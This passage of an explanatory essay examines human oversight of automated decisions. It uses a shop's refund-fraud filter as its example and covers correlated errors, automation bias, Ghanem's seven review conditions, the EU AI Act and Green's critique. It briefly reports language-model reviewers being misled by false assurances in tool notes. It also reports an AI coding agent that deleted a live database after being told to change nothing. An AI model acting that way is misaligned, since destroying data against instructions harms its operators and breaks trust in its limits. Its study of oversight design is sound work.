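Language models that act as reviewers have a similar problem. In *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), models looked for security flaws in software with notes from an analysis program. False assurances that the code contained a safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not significant.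 If people behave similarly, the shop should worry most about how its reviewer responds to the label "harmless".

### Different evidence and different mechanisms

Extra evidence can help the reviewer catch cases that both layers miss because they lack the same information. In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard cases, suppose the shop shows the reviewer login records, which the filter doesn't use, and the reviewer then misses 25 of the hard cases instead of 55. The reviewer's total misses fall from 100 to 70, and joint misses fall from 23 to about 11, whereas training on easy cases barely reduced joint misses.

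This is also why the missile officers with direct sensor data could reject a false display. Reading the extra evidence takes time, and using login records takes away some of customers' privacy. If the shop later gives the same records to the filter, the filter may improve, but an error in the records could then cause mistakes in both layers.

The way a system presents information can also affect how independently people judge. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people estimated sale prices with help from an AI. A standard explanation of the AI's prediction tended to pull their estimates towards the AI's, but an explanation designed to highlight complementary information did not. This indirectly supports showing reviewers what the filter left out, though the experiment didn't measure missed harm.

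Pairing layers that work by different mechanisms can make them less likely to struggle with the same cases, as Yang's results for text-matching rules and language models suggest. Using different AI models alone helps less. Ghanem reports that a majority vote among three programs written by coding agents reduced average failures from about 387 to 131 in one experiment. In another, a vote among five programs from different models achieved less than half of the improvement it would have if the programs had failed independently.

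Ghanem prefers checks with fixed rules where they exist, because they don't share a language model's assumptions, but each rule covers only some kinds of fraud. A rule that holds every refund to a newly added card might catch most account takeovers, but it would not detect a customer who lies about a broken kettle. If the rule catches 80% of the joint misses among hard cases, joint misses fall from 23 to 5. If 3% of legitimate requests involve a new card, the shop has to make 3,000 extra phone calls a year, about 250 hours' work at five minutes each.

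### Time, spare staff and separate managers

Holding a case until someone has reviewed it prevents a timeout from becoming an approval, but it delays the decision. It also works only if reviewers are willing to use the hold. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. The shop should therefore offer the hold before it shows the label.

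Where a hold is impractical, the shop can make the action reversible, for example by issuing a doubtful refund as store credit that can't be spent for a day. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how much a machine may do alone, and describes an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 after being told to change nothing. The company recovered the data from a backup, then separated test data from live data and improved its ability to undo changes.

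Reserve staff can help when a surge in proposals weakens both layers. If proposals arrive at 56 an hour, twice the usual rate, one reviewer who can handle 40 falls behind by 16 every hour. With a second reviewer, the average wait is about a minute and a half. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 5% of harmful cases in normal periods and 55% in bad ones. If reserves kept that rate at 5% all year, joint misses would fall from 14 to 2.5 in 1,000. The two layers would then fail independently, even though the filter would still get worse in bad periods. This assumes the queue was the only reason the reviewer got worse. The shop would also have to pay for trained people who spend most of the year on work they can drop at once.

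Separate management addresses another common cause, which is one manager loosening the filter and shortening reviews to meet the same target. Ghanem recommends that reviewers and the person accountable for the system work outside the team that builds or runs the models. That gives someone the authority to refuse a change, but it slows changes down, and reviewers may learn less about the filter's current weaknesses. Ghanem supports the recommendation with a verification standard and an argument about responsibility, not an experiment. Separate managers can't help if both layers rely on the same faulty fraud policy.

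### A checklist for effective review

Ghanem combines several of these remedies into seven conditions for human review, each with something to measure. The third column assesses the evidence.

| Condition | What the shop could measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: the reviewer can do the task without the filter | Share of seeded cases caught without it | Indirect, such as the drop in unassisted detection after doctors started using AI |
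| Time: the window is longer than a competent review | Review times, windows and queue lengths | Experiments show that short deadlines reduce accuracy |
| Information: the reviewer sees the evidence, its source and the machine's uncertainty | Missing items in decision records | Mixed, since explanations can also increase reliance on the machine |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of cases with a verdict recorded before the label | Tested, with mixed effects on final decisions |
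| Vigilance: the reviewer regularly meets errors | Share of seeded cases caught over time | Indirect, from studies in which people checked more when automation was less consistent |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest | A proposal |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in a drill | A proposal |

Nobody has tested the seven conditions as a package, and Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment. The conditions are still useful for finding obvious gaps. The shop fails the second one because its reviewer has 60 seconds for a 90-second job. Under Ghanem's rules, refunds therefore shouldn't depend on a person approving each one. The shop would have to either let the software act only within limits a person has set in advance, with a way to undo mistakes, or not automate refunds at all.

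### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, hiring and public services. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
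- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since instructions seem to help little. The article does not require reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's output, and it does not limit how often the system and the reviewer may fail together.

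A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for a face from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This second check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may be absent where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or deportation. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates that check a traveller's face.

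These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Two people who review the same match are unlikely to err independently. In the earlier face-search example, a search returned ten wrong faces, and an examiner accepted three of them on average. Suppose five of those faces each fool 50% of examiners and the other five each fool 10%.

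| Arrangement | Wrong faces accepted per search |
|---|---|
| One examiner | 3 |
| Two examiners, if they failed independently | 0.9 |
| Two examiners working separately | 1.3 |
| Two examiners, the second copying the first on half of the faces | 2.15 |

The second examiner is worth having, but copying the first examiner's answer removes half of the benefit. The Act's word "separately" suggests that each person should decide alone, though the Act doesn't explicitly forbid the second from knowing the first one's answer. Its recitals allow both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Even if they work in separate rooms, both know that the program has proposed a match. An agency could reduce the influence of that knowledge by hiding the program's score and mixing in faces the program did not select.

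### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that a person have discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. According to Green, people usually can't correct algorithms in the way these policies assume, so governments can use a required reviewer to justify a flawed algorithm, and the reviewer may take the blame when it fails.

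For the first step, Green cites London police using live face recognition, who judged matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. So frequent disagreement doesn't prove that oversight is good. Green also acknowledges contrary evidence from a Pennsylvania child-welfare agency, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

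*Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a program that predicts whether defendants will offend again, shows the second step most clearly. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the score if they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that a score can't help judges if it may only support decisions they would have made without it. The objection about useful information raises the same problem, but here the court used the reviewer's supposed independence as a reason to permit the system.

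Later evidence supports part of this argument. Agudo and colleagues found that even people who had judged correctly did badly after seeing a wrong assessment. They also cite reports that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only 18% of those it rates as high risk reoffend. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, the 3.2% is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the tool's ratings could be correct even though most of its high-risk ratings are wrong.

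Other results count against a sweeping version of Green's first step. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did better with AI support, though the system was carefully tested and its users were specialists, which is closer to what Green recommends than to what Green criticises. An imperfect reviewer, such as the one who copied 30% of the labels, can be better than none.

Ghanem defends a narrower role for people. Someone must decide what the system is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it, but they don't need to approve every action to do so. This avoids relying on a tired reviewer to catch each error. But if the accountable person has no real power over the system, Green's worry about blame remains.

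Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some of this. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. But a body can describe its oversight without measuring how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch, and the article doesn't require public approval.
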